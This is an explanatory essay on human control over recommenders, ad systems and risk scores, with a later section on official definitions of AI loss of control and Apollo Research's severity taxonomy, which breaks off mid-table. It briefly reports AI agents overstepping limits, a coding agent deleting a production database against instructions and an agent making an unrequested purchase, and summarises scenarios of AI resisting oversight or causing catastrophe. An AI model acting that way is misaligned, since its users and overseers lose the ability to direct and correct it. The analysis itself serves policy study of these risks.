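# What loss of human control over automated decision systems means and how to measure it

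## Which decisions are automated, and who could control them?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people or content, or produces a score or ranking that largely determines one. Such systems choose the posts in a social media feed, place advertisements, estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan and predict whether a defendant will offend again. Editors, media buyers, loan officers and judges used to make most of these choices unaided, and many still make them, now using a computed score.

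The stakes of similar software can differ greatly depending on its use. *A guideline for understanding and measuring algorithmic governance in everyday life* (*Internet Policy Review*) gives the example of two identical algorithms, one that recommends books and one that recommends medical treatments. Recommenders, online advertising and risk scores also differ in who sets the goal and who can intervene, so each needs a separate description.

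### How a recommender builds a feed

A recommender system selects and orders items such as posts, videos or products for each user, usually without a search query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by academics and by staff of companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, describes the sequence of steps that many of these systems follow.

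Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough step called candidate generation cuts a pool of perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit that user. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in particular ways, such as liking it, commenting on it or watching it to the end. The system combines those predictions into one score per item and sorts the items by score. Many systems finish with a re-ranking pass that compares the items with one another, so that a single topic or source does not fill the screen. The system records how the user responds, and the operator (the company or public body that builds or runs the system) uses those records to retrain the model.

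*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that these systems predict how a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. The predictions rely mostly on records of past behaviour. By his estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Predictions for individual users are still poor. On most platforms, he reports, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The systems do much better in the aggregate, at finding posts that will appeal to a large audience or to a small, specific one.

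These steps can be seen in unusual detail at X, formerly Twitter, which added the working weights to its published ranking code on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian technology press. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer traced the code with the help of AI, reports that the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts for each fresh request, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The model makes about sixty predictions per post, and the system multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the post's link 20, which is 40 times the weight of a like, a ratio Antipov also gives. The system then adjusts the total. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the viewer does not follow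 keeps 75%.

These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report a post. The formula does not count the likes or reports the post has already received. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score at all. Readers of the code easily misunderstood this, and a mistaken claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, which is the ratio of the two weights.

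### Two posts and one weight

A made-up case with two posts and two reactions shows how much depends on the weights. Let the score be

score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(comment),

where P(like) and P(comment) are the predicted probabilities that this user will like the post or comment on it.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score with comment weight 5 | Score with comment weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
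| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

With a comment weight of 5, post B comes first. If the operator cuts the weight to 1, post A comes first, even though the user has done nothing different and neither post has changed. The order flips at a weight of 3, where 0.10 + 0.01*w* equals 0.04 + 0.03*w*.

The operator sets the weight each interaction gets in ranking. Facebook did this on a large scale after it began in 2018 to rank posts by a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". Narayanan reports, based on leaked internal documents, that a reshare at first weighed 30 times as much as a like, and that the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020. X has changed its weights too. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites figures from March 2023 that weighted a reply 27 times as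 much as a retweet, and a like half as much as a retweet. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with 10 in August 2026. The two ratios are not exactly comparable because the prediction models may have changed in between, but X did not need users' agreement to change the weights.

The model estimates its probabilities from users' behaviour. If this user stopped commenting on posts like B, the model's estimate of P(comment) would fall, and once it dropped below 0.022, post A would rank first even at the old weight. The user therefore influences the ranking, but indirectly, because the user sees neither the estimate nor the threshold, and the estimate also depends on the behaviour of similar users.

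The public ordinarily sees neither the weights nor the behaviour. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, writes that platforms hide nearly everything about their feeds except the final output. X is a partial exception. In 2023 it became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, though it kept the weights apart from the code because it adjusted them often. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that a release in January 2026 described the weighted score but left out the values. The August release supplied them. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X still withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether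 a post breaks the rules, saying spammers could exploit them. An outsider who has every weight still lacks the user records from which the probabilities come. Narayanan regards this as a limit on code transparency at any social media platform, since releasing the records would violate users' privacy.

### Proxy objectives and feedback loops

Operators rank by likes and comments because their broader goals, such as advertising revenue, loyal users or a healthier public debate, don't determine which post to show one person at one moment. Clicks are easier to use because the system can record whether a user clicked on each item it displayed. The operator therefore gives the system a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the system maximises in place of what people want from it. The usual proxy is engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time and comments. Stray and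 colleagues' definition of engagement covers behaviours "thought to correlate with value" to users, platforms or others, which leaves open the possibility that they don't.

The correlation can fail. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading thumbnails spread until the company switched to expected watch time. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study finding that X's feed treats outrage as a sign of interest. Operators know that engagement is only a proxy, and they add other signals to the score, such as the credibility of a source or answers to surveys. However, survey answers are scarce compared with the billions of records of behaviour.

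Retraining adds a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data that later shape its outputs. In the example, post B comes first, so more people see it and comment on it, and the next version of the model learns from more data about posts like B than about posts like A. The user's interests may change too. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) describes this loop in notation adapted from Jiang and colleagues. At step *t*, the model Θₜ shows a list of items *a*ₜ, and the user, whose interests are μₜ, responds with clicks *c*ₜ. The next model, Θₜ₊₁, depends on *a*ₜ and *c*ₜ, and the user's next interests, μₜ₊₁, may depend on them too. An operator who looks only at the clicks therefore cannot tell how much of the user's interest in an item already existed and how much the system produced.

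A control loop is the repeated cycle of observing a situation, deciding what to do and acting on it, as when a driver watches the road and corrects the steering. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described how a human supervisor does this through a computer, by planning the task, programming the machine, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong and learning from the result. Rakova and Chowdhury tried to apply that scheme to a recommender and found that it fits in two ways. The user can be the supervisor, who reads the list of items and steers the model by clicking, or the model can be the supervisor, which monitors the user's clicks and steers the user through the list of items. Their diagrams can't show which description is right for a given platform, because that depends on how much the user and the model each influence the other.

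### How an online ad reaches a person

Services funded by advertising often use one recommender for posts and another for ads, with different objectives. The ad system starts with instructions from an outside party, the advertiser, which chooses a goal (such as views, clicks or purchases), a budget and an audience. The audience may be as broad as all adults in a country or as narrow as recent visitors to a website. The advertiser also supplies the ad and either sets a bid or lets the platform bid on its behalf.

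Each time a user opens a page with room for an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. In a common design, it predicts how likely the user is to do what each advertiser wants, multiplies that probability by the bid, often adjusts the result for ad quality, and shows the ad with the highest score. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click and the platform predicts a 1% chance of a click, which gives an expected value of 2 cents. A rival who bids $5 for an ad with a predicted chance of 0.3% loses, because the expected value is only 1.5 cents. The platform charges the winner, records whether the user clicked, and uses the record in later predictions.

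The advertiser thus decides who may see the ad, but the platform's predictions largely determine who among them does see it, and the two groups can differ systematically. Ad systems also have the proxy problem. Narayanan explains that some ads show earwax or toenail fungus because click rates are so low that an image counts as a success if one person in a thousand clicks on it, and the system ignores everyone who is repelled and leaves. Ads can also affect the order of other posts in the feed. According to JOPR, a last step in X's code may reorder posts after the recommender has ranked them, so that ads appear only next to suitable content.

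### How a risk score enters an official decision

Suppose a court wants help deciding whom to release before trial. The operator of the scoring system, which may be a public agency or a contractor, first picks an outcome that its records can show, such as a new arrest before the trial date, and then fits a statistical model to past cases with known outcomes. For each new defendant, a clerk enters facts such as age and earlier convictions, and the model returns a number. The operator has often divided the scale into bands, so the judge reads "low", "medium" or "high" along with the rest of the file before deciding whether to release the defendant.

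An arrest is only a proxy for crime, since it reflects where police patrol as well as what the defendant did. A feedback loop can also form. When a judge detains someone with a high score, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released, so the next version of the model is trained without that information.

The judge in this example is a reviewer, a person who must approve, change or reject a system's output before it takes effect. *A guideline for understanding and measuring algorithmic governance in everyday life* uses a classification from the literature on automated weapons: people are in the loop if they are fully in control, on the loop if they can step in when they see a need, and off the loop if they cannot intervene. In European law, Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated, or off-the-loop, decisions that have significant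 legal or social effects. A person's place in this classification can shift even when the formal procedure stays the same. According to the article, officials and managers find it increasingly hard to go against credit scores, predictions of reoffending or rankings of job candidates, especially when other people can see the output. A reviewer who formally makes every decision may therefore end up stepping in only in exceptional cases.

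### Whose control, and over what

Four groups have some control over these systems. Users provide data through their behaviour and can adjust whatever settings the operator offers. Advertisers choose goals, budgets and audiences. Reviewers can accept or reject an output. Operators can change the code, the objective or the data. Many other people are affected but have little control, such as a defendant whose risk score a judge reads or a musician whose songs a playlist leaves out.

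Control is the ability to set attainable goals, change them and reliably achieve them, and it is always held by some party over some matter. When the operator in the two-post example cut the comment weight, it controlled the order of the feed. A user who preferred post B lost it without notice, while an advertiser in the same feed may have kept the same budget and audience. Controlling the ranking also does not guarantee control over its effects. Facebook meant its 2018 formula to favour posts from friends and family, but Narayanan reports that divisive posts gained reach.

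*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes control by coordinated groups from control by humanity as a whole. A company can control its own system while the public has no control over it. We therefore can't answer whether humans have lost control without specifying which humans we mean and what they would be controlling.

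## What is control, and when does handing over a task amount to losing it?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin, Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Coleman Snell, defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Chin and colleagues observed that much of the writing on loss of control to AI never defines control. Most of it concerns a system that escapes its overseers. They start instead from what people are trying to do. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. On their account, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when courts receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can check.

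### Setting goals and achieving them

The full definition covers only goals that are plausibly attainable and "not a foregone conclusion". Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun rises whatever anyone does. A lottery winner did not control the draw either, since no honest player can win reliably. The party that sets the goal may be a person, a company or a loose community such as mathematicians. Its system is whatever it uses to reach the goal, which could be a thermostat, a fleet of trucks or the party itself.

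The paper expresses this as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system is likely enough to achieve it. A party controls a goal *g* if it has a system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. A reader who can't make her recommender feed show local news may still control whether she gets local news, because a newspaper subscription is also available to her. If the newspaper closes, she loses control of that goal even though the feed has not changed.

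To be in control, a party must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. A tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport can still have a holiday by taking another road or booking a later flight, but may lose both the flight and the holiday by refusing to leave the planned route. This ability can disappear completely, as in a coma, or in one area only, as when a parliament is deadlocked over a single bill. Goals can also drift. For example, someone who watches extreme content suggested by a recommender system may still want a fair and peaceful society but set new, lower-level goals that work against it, such as joining an extremist group.

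The party also needs a working control loop, which the paper divides into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each part can fail while the others work. A truck driver may have the sun in his eyes, or see the road clearly but be too tired to react sensibly, or decide to brake and find the brakes have failed. Recommender systems affect what their users sense. A voter choosing the candidate who best serves her interests depends on what she reads, which a personalised feed filters.

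A control loop can work and still be too weak to handle the disturbances it faces. The law of requisite variety, set out by the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby in 1956, holds that a system needs enough capacity to counter the disturbances in its environment. A heater that keeps a room warm in an ordinary winter may not do so in a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however powerful the heater. A company that can answer one information request may miss its legal deadline if a thousand arrive together. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in practice, and only effective variety counts towards control. They cite studies that link recommenders to addiction and poorer attention, and interpret the harm as more stimulation than people can handle.

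The last requirement for control is that subgoals serve the goals above them. If a delivery company pays a bonus for deliveries but counts them by barcode scans, a driver could earn the bonus by scanning each parcel at the right address and then keeping it. A recommender that ranks content by engagement has a similar fault if it keeps people watching content they would not endorse on reflection.

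Chin and colleagues also discuss the Netherlands' use of AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag welfare applicants as high-risk for fraud. The systems discriminated against certain groups, and in the resulting childcare benefits scandal it emerged that the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Chin and colleagues write that the software "presumably" optimised for flagging people with features related to nationality and income patterns, which was not the intended goal. That is a guess, and the case may equally well show a failure of a different requirement for control. If the software treated nationality as a sign of fraud, the fault was in sensing. If families complained and no official could change the outcome, the loop failed at intervention.

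According to the paper, one event can be read in several of these ways. The space shuttle Challenger was lost after a rubber seal failed in the cold, which is a lack of variety, but NASA launched that morning because its goal of launching quickly had come into conflict with its goal of launching safely. The four requirements are therefore more useful as questions to ask about a case than as categories for sorting cases.

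### Does every missed goal count as lost control?

Chin and colleagues write in their conclusion that losses of control happen all the time, giving missed trains, damaged goods and lost elections as examples. If every such event counts, the term covers almost any disappointment, and measuring lost control would mean counting failures. Their function supports a narrower reading. Because even a reliable ability sometimes fails, *f*(*g*, *s*) can be "yes" for a goal that the party then fails to achieve.

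Suppose a user switches on a setting that hides gambling posts, and we call the setting reliable if it works on at least 95% of days. If it works on exactly 95% of days and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 days is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A single bad day in that period is therefore very weak evidence that the user has lost control. Four or more would be much stronger evidence, because a setting this reliable would fail that often in only about 1.6% of 20-day periods.

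Control also depends on what the party can do after a failure. The paper treats a party that gives up at the first failed goal as having lost control, while one that sets a new goal and carries on may keep control at a higher level. If one truck crashes, for example, the delivery company can send another. If the collision had flooded only four of the Titanic's compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but probably still reached New York. They lost the ship because the collision flooded five.

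A remaining weakness of this definition is that what counts as plausible and reliable depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal. A user could then count as being in control of her feed merely because she has learned to expect little from it. To find out whether she has lost control, we have to hold the goal and the required reliability fixed and compare what she can do before and after the change.

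### Must a system follow human reasons?

Another account of control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force without a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, since someone who only presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that involving people does not make them effective, particularly when a system works much faster, or on a much larger scale, than they can.

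The theory has two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them to account for its effects.

Tracking depends on what a system would do if circumstances were different. The paper adapts this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrates it with an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The classifier gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Suppose a user has good reason to avoid posts about dieting. Her feed tracks that reason if it leaves such posts out and would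 include them again if the reason went away. If the feed contains no diet posts this week by luck, it gives her what she wants but doesn't track her reason.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classical control engineering, which focuses on the causal link between a controller and a machine. On the tracking view, a person can have control without operating anything, as long as the system's behaviour would change if that person's reasons changed.

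People have several kinds of reasons at once. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* describes a scale of these reasons, from values and norms to plans and intentions. A firefighter's intention to reassign a decision is close to the robot's next action, while the plan to rescue every victim is further from it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow the closer reasons perfectly and still fail to follow the more distant ones. A feed that responds to every click may satisfy a user's wish to watch one more video but defeat her plan to sleep.

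Critics also dispute what counts as a reason. The firefighting article reports their objection that applications of the theory track motivating reasons, which are mental states such as the wish to see the next video. They argue that responsibility depends on normative reasons, which are facts such as having to drive in the morning. They add that a fact is the same for everyone, so tracking it can't show who in particular is responsible. If they are right, the theory has to rely on tracing to settle responsibility.

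Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a system can be under meaningful human control if it follows the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even when it doesn't follow those of the person operating it. They also count an unlawful attack as controlled if a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't follow the laws of war, since the weapon does what the commander wants. By the same reasoning, a feed that serves only its operator's wish for advertising revenue could be under meaningful human control even if its users have no control over it. For questions about users or advertisers, the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* works better because it always refers to a particular party and goal.

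The tracing condition is most useful where several people share a task. In one of the philosophers' examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. The same could happen in a court if a contractor knows that a risk score is unreliable for some defendants but the judge who signs the decision does not.

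Neither condition is easy to apply directly. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), they are high-level requirements, and designers still lacked general system properties for meeting them. In research on partly automated driving, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses behavioural measures and questionnaires to examine how the objective measures relate to drivers' own sense of control.

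### When delegation adds control

Handing over a task can give a person more control than before. In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) notes that people often introduce a technology to improve their control over a task and then, understandably, fear that it will take control away from them. The Living Library's description of the book extends the paradox to politics, where citizens delegate power to representatives to govern themselves better, but their lack of direct control may then feed populism. Chin and colleagues take the paradox to mean that more control in one area tends to bring less in another. For example, a company that hires experts to solve a difficult problem and then dictates how they work may get a worse solution.

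*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, the trust one can have in the machine's performance. Whoever delegates a task usually gives up some direct control in return for indirect control. This is a good exchange only while the trust is justified, so they need a way to check that it is.

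Together these accounts suggest four questions for telling whether a party has only delegated a task or has lost control of it. Can the party notice when the system makes a mistake? Can the party correct the mistake? Can the party take the task back? How much time, effort and money would each of these take?

To notice a system's errors, the party that hands over a task needs information that doesn't come from the system. A driver who meets a "road closed" sign learns that her navigation app was wrong, but a judge who detains a defendant because of a high risk score gets no such information about the score.

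Taking a task back requires skills and staff that may disappear while the system is running. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which some participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who never had the assistant. Another study they cite found that endoscopists who continuously used AI detected fewer adenomas, a type of benign tumour. The payments company Klarna cut its headcount after reporting that an AI assistant handled two-thirds of its customer service chats. It later said it had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna could take the work back, so this looks more like delegation than loss of control, but its service got worse and it had to recruit new staff.

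An operator's control over a system depends partly on the cost of stopping it. Suppose stopping the system would cost the operator *C*, and leaving an error in place would cost it *E*. An operator that considers only its own money will stop the system only if *E* is greater than *C*. Its off switch therefore gives it control over large errors but not small ones, and as *C* rises, it will tolerate more serious errors. If the operator bears all of *C* while other people bear most of the harm, it may keep the system running even when the total harm exceeds *C*.

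### Five test cases

The table applies these questions to five cases, each of which tests a different part of the accounts.

| Case | Notice errors? | Correct them? | Take the task back? | Cost of doing so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver who can ignore the navigation app | Often | Yes | Yes | Low on familiar roads |
| A contented user who could not change the feed | Perhaps | No | Only by leaving | Loss of the service |
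| A user who could change the feed but never tries | Unknown | Yes, if the settings work | At least in part | Low |
| A firm that can switch a system off only at ruinous cost | Probably | Depends on its other options | In theory | Ruinous |
| A user whose goals the system has changed | Unlikely | Yes, but she sees no need | Yes, but she sees no need | Low in money |

A driver who follows a navigation app is delegating. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) separates a driver's strategic reasons, such as going home, from tactical ones, such as overtaking, and operational ones, such as steering. The app chooses a route, but the driver still picks the destination and steers. An app that reports a closed road and suggests another route even helps her reset her goals. But while she can see that a road is closed, she may never discover that the app's route was ten minutes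 slower than the best one, so she has more control over whether she arrives than over how long the trip takes.

A user might like cooking videos and have a feed full of them, but be unable to change the feed if she wanted something else. Under the set-and-get-goals definition, she is satisfied but not in control, because she would receive the videos whatever she did. The tracking condition gives the same answer if the videos would keep coming after she grew tired of them. If the system would instead detect her boredom from her clicks and adapt, she has some influence over the feed, and it was wrong to describe her as unable to change it. These situations can't be distinguished by surveying users only about whether they are happy.

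The accounts conflict over a user who could change the feed but never tries. Control is an ability, which suggests that she has it, but effective variety depends on what a party will do in practice, and she does nothing. Whether she has control may depend on why. If she is content and would use the settings as soon as the feed got worse, she has control. If she doesn't know the settings exist, or gave up on them long ago, she has control in name only. The operator's records would be the same in both cases, because the settings are never changed.

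The firm formally has direct control, because it can override the system by switching it off. Chin and colleagues describe a similar case, where an organisation buys an AI system at great expense and then can't easily change the system's goals. They distinguish being reluctant to replace such a system from being unable to, as when software runs on a blockchain and can't be stopped. By the cost threshold, the off switch gives the firm control only over errors that are worse than ruin. Its control over ordinary errors depends on cheaper options, such as restoring an earlier version or disabling a single feature. If it has no such options, it has lost control over those errors, even though the off switch still works.

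The hardest case is a user whose goals the system has changed, because she may seem to have full control. She sets goals, achieves them and sees nothing to correct. If only her lower-level goals have changed, the set-and-get-goals account can still identify a loss of control, since those goals now work against her higher ones. The paper adds that such a shift can feel to her like an authentic preference. If her highest goals have changed as well, the conflict disappears and she is in control under the account's definition.

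Meaningful human control draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which requires the process that leads to a decision to be the agent's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this to exclude brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging. The test of control is then how a person acquired her goals, whatever they are. This test is hard to apply because friends, teachers and books also change people's goals. We might ask whether she would have accepted the process if she had understood it beforehand, although we can't ask her earlier self. How strongly recommender systems change preferences in practice is an empirical question.

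### Influence, autonomy and domination

Control differs from influence, which is any effect on an outcome. The user in the earlier two-post example has influence because commenting less can eventually change the ranking. She would have control only if she could choose an order for the posts and reliably get it.

A person's autonomy concerns whether her goals and decisions are her own. Engineers instead use the word for a machine's ability to work without human intervention. A patient confined to bed may have firm goals of her own but little ability to achieve them, so she has autonomy but little control. A user whose goals a system has changed may have control but little autonomy, if she reliably gets what she wants but wants it only because the system led her to.

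In one tradition of political philosophy, a person is dominated if someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if they never do. X can change how much a reply counts in its ranking without asking users, so a user who likes today's ranking still depends on the company's decisions. Bales (2024), discussed by Chin and colleagues, uses "domination" more narrowly, for AI systems that actively exercise power over humans. Bales separates this from incapacitation, in which AI undermines people's power to get desirable things, and from disenfranchisement, in which AI plays the key role in determining humanity's future. Incapacitation is the closest of the three to losing control, and it doesn't require anyone to dominate. For example, a company that receives a thousand information requests at once may lose control of its deadlines even if the senders have no power over it and did not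 coordinate.

### Three objections

A claim that someone has lost control needs a baseline, such as an earlier period in which the same party could do more. Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021) the objection that people can't lose control they never had, and they agree that nobody has ever had absolute control. But partial control can still shrink. A judge who used to weigh every bail case and now follows the score in nearly all of them may have less control than before. The objection has some force for users. Newspaper readers never chose the front page, and someone who joined a platform after it began ranking posts never controlled their order there. It is more accurate to say that such users lack control than that they have lost it.

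A deeper objection is that nobody can control social systems at all. According to Chin and colleagues, Watson and Brezovec (2025) regard such systems as self-reproducing and argue that outsiders can disturb them but never command them. They recommend "attunement", which means intervening in ways that fit how the system already works. The reply is that this advice resembles indirect control. A delivery company can set incentives and constraints that make punctual deliveries likely without steering its drivers' trucks. On this view, the two sides disagree largely about framing.

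That reply seems too quick, because it matters whether the outcomes are reliable. Facebook's 2018 ranking formula gave the company precise control over the order of posts but not over the effects of that order. Watson and Brezovec's scepticism is therefore plausible for a feed's effects on public debate, but much less so for the order of its posts.

Nyholm (2022) objects instead that more control is not always better. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people can be a grave wrong, as in slavery. Control can also be direct or indirect, and robust or fragile. Vacek (2023) replies that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable. Chin and colleagues avoid much of the dispute because their account doesn't require humans to control AI systems, only the things humans care about. Their definition also doesn't make control good in itself, since a party can be in control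 while pursuing a terrible goal.

Nyholm's point still affects how we should interpret a measurement of control. An operator that gets better at steering what its users buy has gained control, but its users may be worse off. Chin and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which a state that uses AI to restrict speech gains control while its citizens lose it. They add that control is not always zero-sum. Three companies supplied an estimated 88% of businesses' paid access to large language models in late 2025, so a failure at one of them could make many firms lose control at once, without anyone gaining it.

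## How do definitions treat losses short of catastrophe?

If control is the ability to set and achieve goals, a user who can no longer keep gambling posts out of her feed has lost some of it. In laws and official reports, "loss of control" refers to something larger, usually an AI system that nobody can direct any more, but definitions differ on how large the loss must be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, looked for but did not find a definition that policymakers could apply. They concentrated on two that many experts had helped to write, one European and one international, and even these differed on whether loss of control had already happened.

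### What the official wordings require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Under this wording, a loss of control can be brief and do limited harm. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a production database despite an instruction to change nothing. In another case, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Neither user could reliably direct the system. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such mishaps, because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

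The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence produced for governments with help from more than 100 experts, used a stricter definition. AI systems had to be operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noted that this left open whether a case where recovery was possible but very expensive would count as loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases, requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, keeps the 2025 wording.

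Bengio and colleagues narrow the term in another way. In a footnote, they separate active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control weakens. Their chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. They partly discuss the passive kind in a chapter on human autonomy, which is where judges who stopped questioning a risk score would belong.

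In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The Act doesn't define loss of control. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are, defines it as any of seven behaviours: an AI system acts against its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without permission, exceeds its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, resists oversight, or behaves in any other unpredictable way that harms humanity.

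| Definition | Irreversible? | AI acts on its own? | Serious harm? | Could a recommender qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | No | Only through the test for systemic risk | Only if it runs on a model the code covers |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Nearly: no clear way back | Yes | Not stated | Only if it is a general-purpose system |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | No, but recovery must be extremely costly | Yes | In effect, since the chapter covers severe scenarios | Only if it is a general-purpose system |
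| California SB 53 | No | Not stated | Yes: death or bodily injury | Only if it is a frontier model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Yes, by departing from instructions or intentions | Only in the seventh alternative | Yes, on the wording alone |

Most of these definitions exclude an ordinary recommender, regardless of what it did. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that can only rank videos is not general-purpose. But the boundary is becoming less clear as operators build general-purpose models into their feeds. X, for example, already uses Grok to predict whether posts break its rules.

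Facebook's 2018 ranking formula is a useful test because it had effects the company did not intend. It never met the European definition, since Facebook could still modify the formula, and did. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal wording, one could argue that the system pursued an unintended goal, because it favoured divisive posts when the company wanted more posts from friends and family. One could also argue that it followed its programming exactly. Users don't figure in either argument, because the bill's test is whether a system behaves as its "designers or operators" intended. A feed that does exactly what its operator intends therefore can't qualify under those clauses, however little say its users have.

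The requirement that a loss be nearly irreversible is also unusual outside AI. Stix and colleagues looked at other safety-critical industries and found that "loss of control" can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path or that a car has turned away from the driver's intended course. Pilots train to recover from such events, which count as losses of control even when the recovery succeeds.

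### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the risks of advanced AI to find out what researchers mean by loss of control in practice. They looked for passages that explained, step by step, how an AI system could bring about some outcome, and kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions: those in the European code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and the 2025 editions of the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus. Only 12 scenarios described an outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost, and the researchers based a taxonomy with three degrees on these.

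Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain, such as the deleted database. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can eventually contain, but with difficulty. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation. Stix and colleagues concluded that writers on the subject don't use the term for small mishaps, and they reserve it for the two higher degrees.

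The line between Deviation and Bounded loss comes from American disaster planning. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security set cost thresholds for events of national importance. The threshold was $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted the higher figure for inflation to about $1.4 billion. Using the lower one would not have changed how any of the 12 scenarios were classified, but a real incident costing $500 million, for example, would have counted as a loss of control instead of a Deviation.

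### Working the scale

The taxonomy has two dimensions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. They score both dimensions from 0 to 100 with the same formula:

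score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

With a denominator of about 14.74, a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. A cost of $100 million has a logarithm of 8, so it scores 800 / 14.74, or about 54. The table applies the formula to other costs, including those of some of the 12 scenarios.

| Event or threshold | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A purchase by an AI agent | $31 | 10 |
| Lower national threshold | $100 million | 54 |
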